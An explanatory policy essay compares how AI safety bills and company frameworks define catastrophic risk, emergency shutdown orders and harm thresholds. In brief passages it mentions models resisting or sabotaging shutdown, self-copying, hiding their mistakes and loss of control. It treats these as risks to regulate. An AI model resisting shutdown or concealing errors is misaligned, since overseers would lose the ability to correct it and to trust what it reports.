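SB 53 leaves each company to decide how much risk is too much. The FRONTIER Act would set a standard for the largest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions are good enough.

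The standard has the clumsy name "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Precautions meet it if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In symbols, a model passes if

B > p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + …

where B is the expected benefit, and each possible catastrophe has a probability p and a cost C. The bill doesn't contain this formula, but it is the simplest way to read the definition.

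Suppose that assessors value a life at $10 million, roughly what American agencies use when judging safety rules, and that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives, or $1 billion, and a popular model could easily bring larger benefits. If the attack would instead kill all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 8 million lives, or $80 trillion, more than twice the annual output of the United States. On this reading, extinction would count far more than any other disaster, although the bill never mentions it.

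The calculation depends on probabilities that nobody has a reliable way to measure. Expert estimates of AI risk can change enormously with the format of the question. An assessor who put the chance of extinction at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand would calculate a cost of $80 million and approve the model. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, or whether they include a company's profits.

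Another weakness of the test is that it compares total benefits with total risks. A model whose benefits are ten times its risks passes, even if a cheap safeguard would halve the risks. The "unreasonable risk" standard in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act was vaguer, but under it a court could have found it unreasonable to omit such a safeguard.

Failing the test would not by itself take a model off the market. The assessor would recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The assessor would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The assessor would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce only if the failure posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would have 72 hours to do so.

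### What does "imminent" mean?

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only that the risk be present or impending, even if the deaths it could cause are far off. A model on public sale that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent would qualify even if nobody had yet tried.

Companies would surely argue for a stricter reading, in which the harm itself must be close. They could point out that almost every catastrophic risk is "present" once a model exists, so the literal reading makes the word "imminent" nearly redundant. The bill's emergency procedure gives them some support, since it lets the Secretary skip advance notice when the risk is too imminent to allow it, which implies that "imminent" refers to timing. The choice of reading would probably matter more than whether the figure was 50 or 100.

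This part of the bill does not require the Secretary to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. The Secretary could therefore stop a model whose benefits outweigh its risks, although the power is optional and a sensible Secretary would consider the downsides of a ban.

### How an emergency order would work

An order could suspend a model's development, its release or its use inside the company, or restrict only some of these. For example, the Secretary could let hospitals keep using a model but cut off anonymous customers. It would normally extend to modified versions, so a company could not escape it by retraining the model slightly and changing its name. The procedure has five steps:

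1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that the risk exists. The company normally receives notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand.
2. Within 10 days the company may ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. At the hearing the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. To continue, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that sets out the facts.
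4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as needed, but must make a new finding on current facts each time.
5. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets its conditions or the risk has passed.

The government therefore has the burden of proof, but the burden is rather weak. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, also presides over the hearing, and the bill doesn't specify how much evidence is "adequate". Apart from constitutional challenges, no court can review the order until it becomes final, so a company could lose its main product for about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Even then, the judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it.

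The penalties are much heavier than California's. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

An order would bind the developer and people knowingly acting with the developer, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. It could cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it, so the emergency power would not cover equally dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less computation.

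### The same number, put to a different use

California's legislators chose the threshold of more than 50 victims for a law about disclosure, where a low threshold makes companies assess and describe more dangers. The Attorney General can punish a company for failing to publish a framework without proving that a model would kill more than 50 people.

In the emergency section of the FRONTIER Act, the same number limits when the government can act. Officials could not use the emergency power against a model that could help someone poison a restaurant with 40 guests, however certain they were of the danger. Raising the number would protect companies further. The LessWrong post points out that the bill's strongest provisions (the emergency orders and the standard for assessors) apply only to dangers above the threshold, while companies must report much smaller events.

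There is good reason to restrain the government here, because a Secretary who could suspend any model that posed a "serious" risk could use the power against a company that had annoyed the President. The bill also makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a company could ask a court to strike down an order issued any other way. Officials could still use other laws against smaller harms, but few of those laws would let them act before any harm occurred.

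However, the figure of 50 is hard to apply before a disaster, because the Secretary can only forecast the number of victims, and a lawyer for the company will dispute the forecast. A pathogen, for example, might infect five people or five million. Like SB 53, the bill sets no minimum probability, so the argument in court would mostly be about how likely the disaster was, which the figure would not help to settle.

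On the day H.R. 9925 was introduced, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced a rival bill that relies less on numbers, the AI Kill Switch Act. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes emergency powers for the Department of Homeland Security over systems that could cause "catastrophic harm". According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the emergencies include a loss of control, and ignoring a shutdown order could cost $20 million a day.

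This bill does set numerical thresholds for reporting, but they are lower. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* gives them as 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from a model's unintended conduct. Companies would also have to report a model that sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut down, whether or not it harmed anyone. That makes sense for a bill about keeping control of models, since resisting shutdown is itself a warning sign.

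### "Severe risk" without a definition

OpenAI had proposed its own federal law in June 2026, the same week as the Obernolte–Trahan draft and an executive order from Trump. The order focused on voluntary checks of models before release and, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), gave the National Security Agency the job of evaluating risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI preferred a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, and wanted its evaluations to become compulsory for the most capable models.

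The main term in OpenAI's paper is "severe risk". Companies would have to evaluate severe risks, explain how they had reduced them and protect employees who reported them. They would also remain liable for "severe harms". Khan (2026), in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that OpenAI never defines "severe risk". OpenAI's paper covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, but sets no threshold for how bad any of these must be to count as severe.

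The omission would hurt employees most. If an engineer told a regulator that a model was getting better at hiding its mistakes and the company dismissed her, she would have to show that she had reported a severe risk to win her case. The company would reply that hidden mistakes are a nuisance. Fatima Faisal Khan argues that a retaliation case needs more precision than the paper provides. Khan also objects to the wording on liability. Courts usually ask whether a company behaved carelessly, but liability under OpenAI's principle depends on how bad the result was, which could leave the victims of large but not "severe" harms without a remedy.

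The paper was a policy proposal, not a bill, and OpenAI expected others to work out the details. Khan doubts this would be quick. Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of which incidents counted was still not settled.

The vague term also had limited effect because nobody could use it to stop a model under OpenAI's plan. The government's evaluators could recommend precautions but not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan observes that the system would therefore be weakest when the evaluators were busiest. She accepts that publicity and liability may be enough for most risks, but argues that they are not enough for the worst ones, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

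### Anthropic's draft and the judge

Anthropic took a stronger position that June. Khan notes that it proposed testing based on aviation safety, with a government that could block or reverse the release of models that failed. But the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would not let the government stop a model on its own authority. The bill uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, 50 people and $1 billion, with a shorter list of causes.

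To stop a model, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal court for an order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would need to make a detailed case separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

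The FRONTIER Act lets the government stop a model before the company goes to court, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available while the government goes to court. The choice between them depends on which mistake is worse. A wrongful ban can cost a company billions and deprive people of a useful tool until a court ends it. A wrongful release might kill people or put a model's weights beyond anyone's reach, which no later judgment could reverse. The argument for Anthropic's approach is distrust of the officials who would hold the power to stop models. That distrust had some basis, since Hashim describes the company as the target of a "capricious executive branch".

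Safety advocates were still angry. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that evaluators would not need a licence and would therefore compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

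Hashim thinks the draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment. His larger complaint is that, under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as safe. Because the draft would also override state laws, only another act of Congress could tighten the rules.

The number itself offended some people because it seemed to set an acceptable number of deaths. The phrase "more than 50 people" can look callous, particularly in a bill written by a company that sells the product, but the complaint partly misreads the definition. Both bills set the threshold by the risk of that many casualties, so the government does not have to wait for people to die. Ordinary criminal law and claims for damages still apply when fewer people are killed. The objection is stronger if it is about who can act in advance. Below the threshold,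 the government does not have the new power to prevent harm, and victims' families have to rely on remedies that come afterwards.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms. The main question, whether a judge must approve an order before it takes effect, still had no clear answer.

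### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also use the idea of catastrophic risk to divide power between the federal government and the states. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports about such risks. They could still, for example, pass laws to protect children or regulate how businesses use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the clause targets. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, had already described the June draft as a threat to all three.

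The word "new" leaves some doubt about this, because California could argue that obligations in force since January 2026 are not new, although the sponsors clearly intend otherwise. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they are not among the three subjects. That matters because the July bill has no whistleblower rules of its own. A state might even be able to revive the RAISE Act's original ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, since a simple ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reports.

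Khan's main worry about OpenAI's plan was that Congress might override state law before the federal system worked, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act has the same problem. Its clause on state laws has no delayed start, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks, and independent assessments would begin even later, once the government had licensed assessors. The Department of Commerce would have 180 days to set up its system for reporting incidents and catastrophic risks. The emergency power also has no delayed start, so until that system was running, the Secretary could stop a model over a catastrophic risk but would have no official channel through which companies had to report one.

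## What do "extreme", "severe" and "catastrophic" mean in company policies?

The thresholds in SB 53 are far lower than those some AI companies had already set for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic published policies in 2023 on the most serious dangers of their models, and both have used figures in the thousands of deaths. Under these policies, the companies test a model for particular dangerous abilities and add precautions if it has them. Researchers at both companies helped develop this approach and called the dangers "extreme", a word with no fixed legal meaning.

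### "Extreme", a word for testers

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers routinely test models for abilities that could cause very large-scale harm. It was published in May 2023, the same month as the extinction statement. About half of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and others worked at OpenAI and Anthropic.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines extreme risks as those that would be "extremely large in scale", even relative to how widely people use the model. A risk can be recognised by the amount of damage, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental losses, or by disruption of the social and political order, for which the paper gives no figure. Its examples of disruption are a war between states, widespread loss of power by the public and governments,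 and "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse". The last is a much lower threshold than the others, since many people would say that social media has already caused this.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to find out whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

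This purpose probably explains why "extreme" suited them better than "existential". Testers can check whether a model helps an amateur build a weapon, but they can't test whether humanity would recover from the attack. "Tens of thousands" of deaths is also only just above the 10,000 that Bostrom and Ćirković considered too few for a global catastrophe, so a risk can be extreme in this sense and still be far from existential.

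The word "extreme" soon became looser. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) gives no figure. It describes dangers that range from mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance to an irreversible loss of control over AI, which could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". An extreme risk in this sense can lead to extinction but does not have to. The paper's 25 authors include David Krueger, who had the idea for the extinction statement, and four researchers at Chinese universities. They do not explain why they chose the word, but it let them describe the whole range of dangers without agreeing on how bad the outcome was likely to be.

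They also answer the objection that focusing on future harms distracts from present ones. They argue that the two often have similar causes and remedies, so dealing with one doesn't mean neglecting the other.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Bengio and colleagues thought laws would take too long, so they asked major companies to make "if-then" commitments in the meantime. A company would announce in advance which precautions it would take if tests found a particular dangerous ability. The journal *Science* published their paper on 20 May 2024. The next day, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies made commitments of this kind, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

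According to the UK government, each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models. The framework would state when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate precautions. Each company promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. The companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their frameworks.

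"Severe" describes how bad the harm would be, while "intolerable" describes a risk judged unacceptable. A model that could help to make a weapon might pose a severe risk that its developer still considers tolerable because the safeguards are good. The commitments let each company define both words, with advice from governments and others. A company could therefore make its promise easy to keep by setting a very high threshold.

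The original signatories included OpenAI, xAI, the South Korean companies Samsung and Naver, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu.ai. A Chinese company therefore accepted the term "severe risks" the day before China's government did not join the ministers' statement on such risks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, counts 20 signatories in all, including Anthropic, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

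The promise to publish a safety framework was easiest to keep for companies that had already published one. In a progress report before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, which was five months older than the promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also dated from 2023. Meta had released its Frontier AI Framework by April 2025, when OpenAI credited it as an influence. The more demanding part of the promise, not to develop a model that is too dangerous, applies only when a company has such a model. OpenAI first reached its own highest threshold in the summer of 2026.

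### OpenAI's "severe harm"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) defines severe harm in a footnote as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI explains there that it also guards against many smaller harms, and that it set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention.

The definition helps OpenAI to decide which abilities to track. An ability qualifies if the danger it creates meets five criteria:

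- there is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm;
- OpenAI can measure the ability;
- the possible harm is severe by the definition above;
- nobody could cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with tools available in 2021 and without frontier AI;
- the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

Three groups of abilities qualified in 2025: biological and chemical work, computer hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI set two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without human help. OpenAI warns that such a pathogen could kill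 millions.

A High model needs strong safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model needs them even during development, and the policy is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified them. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI uses the figure in its definition of severe harm to decide which abilities to study, but its tests measure what a model can do, so nobody has to estimate likely deaths to apply these thresholds. The figure fits self-improvement least well. One test for Critical is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This would not injure anyone by itself, but OpenAI is concerned that new dangers would appear faster than people could detect and control them.

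### From thousands of victims to 50

*ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing whether AI agents help malicious users, reports that Anthropic's 2023 policy defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's "severe" therefore meant about as much harm as Anthropic's "catastrophic", and both meant far more harm than "catastrophic" does in California.

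| Text | Term | Victims | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Extreme risk | Tens of thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars, economic or environmental |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars, economic |
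| SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion, property only |

In OpenAI's policy, "thousands" of deaths or injuries must mean at least 2,000, which is 40 times the threshold in California's SB 53. "Hundreds of billions" of dollars must mean at least $200 billion, which is 200 times SB 53's threshold. OpenAI's financial threshold is therefore much higher relative to its threshold for deaths and injuries, at about $100 million per victim compared with $20 million in SB 53.

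California's definition in SB 53 has a lower threshold than OpenAI's, but it also differs in which harms it counts. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to shut down a country's payment systems for weeks, and businesses lose $300 billion in trade. That would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition. It might not count under SB 53, which includes economic losses only if they are property damage and excludes cyberattacks that people direct. Anthropic's 2023 definition required that the model "directly caused" the devastation and that the devastation would not have happened otherwise, whereas under SB 53 a material contribution is enough.

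The gap matters most for disasters with between 51 and about 2,000 victims. If a company's testers conclude that a model could help someone release a toxic gas and injure 300 people, this would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's policy. It could still be a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53. A large developer would then have to address it in its published framework and summarise its assessment when it released the model, even if its own policy set a higher threshold. The developer could still use the higher threshold for decisions that SB 53 leaves to it, such as when to stop training.

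The two definitions differ less in practice than their figures do. A model that can guide an amateur through making a known chemical weapon might contribute to an attack with 60 victims or one with 6,000, and the same test measures that ability in both cases. A company can therefore use one set of tests for both definitions, but its policy needs wording that covers the smaller disasters.

### One company, two documents

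OpenAI dealt with this by writing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties. This document serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as a public summary of the one that the EU's Code of Practice requires. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May that the Preparedness Framework would remain the basis of its approach, including practices that go further than the law requires.

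California's law uses the term "catastrophic" risks and the EU's uses "systemic" risks, so OpenAI's new document uses "systemic" for both. Its definition covers foreseeable and material risks of "severe harm", including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

OpenAI uses "severe harm" in two senses. In the Preparedness Framework it starts at thousands of victims, while in the Frontier Governance Framework it includes an incident that kills 51 people. OpenAI warns readers that the older document may define catastrophic risk differently, but not that the threshold for "severe harm" differs between the two documents.

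OpenAI's summary of California's figure also leaves out injuries. It mentions only "fatalities", so an attack that mainly injured people could meet the legal definition but not the figure in OpenAI's document. The omission probably has no legal effect, because the figure is only an example of what the definition includes and a company cannot narrow a statute by paraphrasing it. But it could mislead an employee who reads only the company's version.

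The new document sorts models into three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation. For hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper two tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. But only the Preparedness Framework pairs the Critical threshold with an instruction to halt development. The new document's corresponding rule is that OpenAI won't release a model if the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels", which OpenAI itself determines.

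This could matter in court, because SB 53 penalises a large developer for not following its framework, and OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as that framework. If OpenAI broke its promise to halt development, the Attorney General would need another legal basis for a case. The Attorney General might cite OpenAI's description of the two documents as together setting out its practices, or use SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Either argument would be harder to make than showing that a company ignored its official framework.

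The separation has some merit, since a company that faced a penalty for every promise would promise less. But it also makes OpenAI's most demanding promise one of the hardest to enforce.

### One document for two laws

A company could also put everything in a single document. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, wrote a sample for companies to adapt. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) uses "we" to mean a hypothetical developer, so it's easy to mistake for a real company's policy.

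The August 2025 version adopted the term "systemic risk" from the EU's Code of Practice. It describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It specifies a number of deaths only in the tier for chemical and biological weapons, where "mass casualties" means more than 100 deaths. A company that copied only this tier would miss some disasters that California's definition covers.

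In November 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53, METR published a version for both laws. A key shows which passages are based on the EU's rules, which on SB 53, and which on neither. The new version has a section on risks from models that only the company's own staff use, a subject on which SB 53 requires reports. It also keeps closer to the EU's definition. When deciding which further risks to assess, the company now considers whether they could spread along the value chain, which the August version did not mention.

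With a single document, employees have one set of rules and readers can see which law each rule comes from. But METR says it does not believe its example "reduces risks to acceptable levels", and that it would not recommend the same contents if the law did not require them. A company could use the template to meet both regulators' documentation requirements and still have a dangerous model.

### What OpenAI loosened in 2025

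Several changes in the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework weakened the original. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it could release a High model once safeguards had "sufficiently" reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a stronger requirement because the company now explains in more detail what "sufficiently" involves. The added detail helps, but OpenAI still decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, found it "very unclear" how certain the company had to be that its safeguards against misuse worked.

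Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI presumably reasons that holding back a model does little good when criminals can use a competitor's. But each company could then justify its release by pointing to another's, and the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. SB 53 does not let developers make a similar excuse for information that a rival's chatbot also provides.

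OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in the same revision, explaining that it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the first version had set a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. He accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but did not think this excused the company. He also put OpenAI's argument to its own model o3, whose answer called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended at least studying the risk.

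Three months later, the EU's Code of Practice made "harmful manipulation" one of the four risks that companies must always assess. OpenAI had dropped this risk from its own policy, but it signed the code and now includes the risk in its Frontier Governance Framework. The commitment is still weak, because OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

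The revision also split up a category for models that act on their own. The ability to improve AI got its own High and Critical thresholds, which made the policy on self-improvement more specific. Models' abilities to survive, copy themselves and resist shutdown became a subject for research, because OpenAI thought it did not yet understand well enough how these abilities would cause harm. This second change removed thresholds that would have triggered precautions automatically.

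### The first model over the line

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had Critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards and would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. A significant number of Astra's workloads remained paused, while others continued under the strictest security controls. OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that monitoring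 added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, at considerable expense, but OpenAI may not have followed its policy exactly. The policy requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and some work on Astra continued throughout. OpenAI could answer that it had defined stricter requirements by then, which would have ended the duty to halt. If so, the company can end a halt by writing a standard, without outside approval. A version of Astra has since gone on public sale.

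By then OpenAI had decided that the policy was out of date. Most of the document went back to 2023, when its Critical thresholds were still hypothetical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. Bengio and colleagues had asked for safety cases in 2023, with governments setting the limits and employing experts to check the arguments.

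This would be stricter than the 2025 policy, under which training normally continues until a test shows that a model has reached a threshold. But OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration and its proposals as initial guidelines, and it was still working on a framework to formalise them. If the new rules go into the Preparedness Framework alone, they will be as hard for California to enforce as the promise to halt. The state could penalise OpenAI for breaking them if the company also writes them into its Frontier Governance Framework.

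## Which large harms do the definitions leave out?

OpenAI wrote two documents partly because its definition of severe harm and California's definition of catastrophic risk cover different disasters. Some large harms fall outside both definitions. Applying several definitions to the same examples shows which harms they leave out and which words exclude them.

### Five disasters, four tests

Suppose a company's researchers foresee five ways in which a new model could contribute to a disaster:

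- A terrorist uses the model's expert advice to make a pathogen and releases it once. The outbreak kills 60 people.
- The model attacks company computers without human supervision, at a cost of $1.2 billion.
- Over ten years, several thousand people die because a chatbot built on the model encouraged them to harm themselves or gave them bad medical advice.
- Companies, courts and ministries hand one decision after another to AI, until people can no longer take them back. Nobody dies and nobody loses any property.
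- Hundreds of investment funds rely on the model, and it advises them all to sell on the same morning. Shares lose $500 billion in value, but there is no other damage.

The table applies the definitions in SB 53, the EU's AI Act and the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, along with the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's 2025 policy. It assumes that the model is large enough for each law to cover and that each risk is likely enough to count.

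| Disaster | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act | OpenAI's "severe harm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak that kills 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI-run cyberattack, $1.2 billion | Only if the loss is property | Only if the loss is property | Yes | No |
| Thousands of chatbot deaths over ten years | No | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Slow loss of control over institutions | No | No | Arguable | No |
| Crash that destroys only share value | No | No | Probably | Arguable |

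None of the five disasters meets all four tests, and the slow loss of control does not clearly meet any of them. OpenAI sets by far the highest threshold for deaths, but its definition is the only one that clearly includes the chatbot deaths.

### The words that decide

The outbreak is a single incident even if people keep falling ill for weeks, because all the deaths result from one release. The EU sets no minimum number of deaths, and its Code of Practice always requires companies to assess the risk of biological weapons. OpenAI's definition excludes the outbreak because 60 deaths are far short of "thousands".

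Both American texts apply their $1 billion threshold to losses of "property". If the model's cyberattack destroys data and equipment worth $1.2 billion, the loss is above the threshold. But if $900 million of the $1.2 billion is sales that companies lost while their systems were down, only the other $300 million is likely to count. OpenAI's "economic damage" would include the lost sales, but the total is still far below its threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

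The American texts exclude chatbot deaths because each is a separate event. OpenAI's definition doesn't require a single event, so it could include thousands of such deaths spread over ten years. OpenAI's policy might still not address them, because severity is only one of five criteria an ability must meet before it counts, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out. The abilities OpenAI tracked in 2025 did not include harming users through conversation.

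Under the EU definition, the chatbot deaths could count as harm to public health. A company would reply that much weaker chatbots also give dangerous advice, so the risk is not "specific" to the most advanced capabilities. Even if that argument succeeded, a company that followed the code would have to report each death if it learned that its model had led to it.

The American definitions count only deaths, injuries and damaged property, so they leave out the slow loss of control, which involves none of these. The EU's definition also covers harm to "society as a whole", which is broad enough to include it. But the loss of control that companies must always assess under the code is an inability to direct, change or shut down a model. In this example, people can still do all three with every model, but they have come to depend on the models too much.

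The crash fails both American tests because advising investors to sell is not one of the listed causes. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act also leaves "loss of value of equity" out of its definition of property. The crash fits the EU's definition better because it harms the market directly, Recital 110 mentions economic security, and the funds all suffer from a flaw in one shared model. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes this mechanism, in which several banks that rely on one model unintentionally make similar choices. The main doubt is again whether the risk is "specific" to advanced models, since simple trading programs can also set off a wave of selling. At $500 billion, the crash is large enough for OpenAI's test, but the company does not specify whether a fall in share prices that might reverse within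 a week is "economic damage".

### Is "single incident" the problem?

In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues reviewed academic writing on large-scale harm from AI. They concluded that such harms rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. If that is right, a law that counts only single incidents will miss many of them.

California's legislators considered broader wording. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a draft that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability". Suppose a group uses a model to help carry out five gas attacks in a month, each killing 30 people. The draft could have treated the attacks as one scheme with 150 victims, above its threshold of 100. Under the signed law, each attack would probably count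 as a separate incident, and none would reach the threshold of 51 victims.

The narrower wording matters less before an attack, because SB 53 covers foreseeable risks. A model that can help kill 30 people with gas could probably help kill 60, so its developer would have to assess that danger anyway. The wording matters more after an attack, when the developer has to decide whether a catastrophic risk has become real, which would require it to report the harm.

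Restoring the old wording would not cover the other excluded disasters. Lawyers might call ten years of deaths from a chatbot's bad medical advice a "course of conduct", but SB 53 does not list such advice as a cause. Nor does it list advice to sell shares, so the crash would still be excluded. Even without the list of causes and the single-incident rule, the slow loss of control would count only if the legislature also recognised harms other than casualties and property damage. The critics are right that SB 53 leaves out gradual harm, but the "single incident" wording is only one of the reasons.

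### When the catastrophe itself is gradual

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that an existential catastrophe, like lesser harms, could build up slowly. In the usual account, which the paper calls "decisive", an extremely capable AI causes an abrupt disaster that kills everyone or cripples civilisation for good. Ord even reserves the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events".

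Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The process starts with a local problem, such as an error in one model, which spreads to other systems that rely on it. The failures then make one another worse. Beyond some threshold, a small disturbance is enough to change the whole system abruptly.

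Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Mass surveillance has damaged trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. A society might cope with any one of these problems but not with all of them at once.

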